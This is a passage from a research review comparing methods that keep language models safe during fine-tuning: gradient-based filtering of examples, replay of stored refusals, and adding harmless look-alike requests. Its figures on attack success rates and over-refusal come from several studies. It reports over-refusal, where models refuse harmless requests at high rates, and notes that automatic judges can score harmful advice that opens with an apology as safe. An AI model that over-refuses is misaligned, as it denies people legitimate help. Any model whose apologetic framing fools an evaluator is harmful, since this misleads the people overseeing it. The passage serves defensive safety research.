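Instead of replaying safety examples, a developer can also remove the task examples that weaken safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a filter that first discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch. It then computes the size of each remaining example's gradient and keeps the fifth of the batch closest to the median. This removes many of the short-answer examples that weaken refusals most.

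Training on fewer examples could itself reduce the damage, so the filter should be compared with a random sample of the same size. After training on the filtered Dolly instructions, attacks succeeded 5.8 percent of the time on Qwen2.5 and 4.9 percent on Llama 3.1, about half the rates after training on random examples. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones made the models safer still but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The filter increases computation by 51 percent.

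The next table compares this filter with the two 2025 studies. The attack success rates come from different models and tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| | Alssum and colleagues | Pham and colleagues | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Stored safety prompts with the original model's logits | Refusals spread over categories of harm | Task examples with moderate gradients |
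| Safety data | 250 examples beside 5,000 | 150 examples beside 20,000 | None |
| Attack success without and with the method | 66.0% and 0.5% | About 58% and 20.4% | 36.7% and 10.2% (Qwen2.5, four tasks) |
| Other scores | Math accuracy 22.0% instead of 24.8% | Helpfulness stable | Four general tests within 2 points |

Alssum and colleagues could use even less data. In a harder test, where harmful examples made up a tenth of the math data, attack success was 2.3 percent with 250 stored examples and 3.5 percent with 50. They say task performance fell by less than 2 points, but math performance fell by 2.8 points. That is a difference of 14 answers on 500 problems, which could be due to chance.

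Replay gives stronger protection than filtering when good safety data are available. Filtering is useful when there are none, but it doesn't train the model to refuse anything. Nearly all of these results come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the studies trained only LoRA adapters. Updating all the weights of a much larger model might require a different amount of replay.

### Reducing over-refusal

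Pham and colleagues select only refusals, as does DataRx, so their safety data contains no examples of requests the model should answer. In both studies, over-refusal tended to rise as models became safer. The direct remedy is to store more harmless requests that look harmful, each with a helpful answer.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this on Mistral with both signals on. They kept the total at 500 examples but raised the harmless share from 30 to 50 percent. In two task orders, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8 to 48.0 percent and from 64.6 to 50.0 percent, still far above the original 13.0 percent. Attack success rose from 8.3 to 13.8 percent and from 6.7 to 7.9 percent.

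*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger gain from adding one harmless request, worded like a jailbreak, for every harmful one. An 8-billion-parameter model then refused 30 to 51 percent of such harmless requests instead of 74 to 84 percent, but attack success rose by 3 to 5 points. The researchers kept all the harmful examples, unlike Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, so the model got just as much practice in refusing.

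Including ordinary instructions may also help. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose training data was given more refusal examples but no more general data. The share of general data fell from about 49 to 10.6 percent, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In a later comparison, mixes with 40 to 50 percent general data gave the best balance, although the differences within that range were too small to rank the mixes.

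Other ways of protecting safety can also increase over-refusal. SafeLoRA projects some of the weight changes from fine-tuning onto directions in which the assistant differs from its pretrained version, without adding any examples. When applied to Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered attack success from 38.3 to 20.3 percent but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1 to 43.7 percent.

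Some of replay's apparent advantage may come from the automatic judges that score the responses. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares replay of 47 refusals with SafeGrad, a gradient-based repair method. With five copies of each refusal, replay had a rate of harmful responses in Korean 2.7 points lower than SafeGrad's, but its over-refusal rate in English was about 5 points higher. The paper warns that its judge may react to explicit refusal phrases, which replay trains the model to use. A response that opens with an apology and then gives harmful advice could therefore be scored as safe, and no person had read the responses to check.
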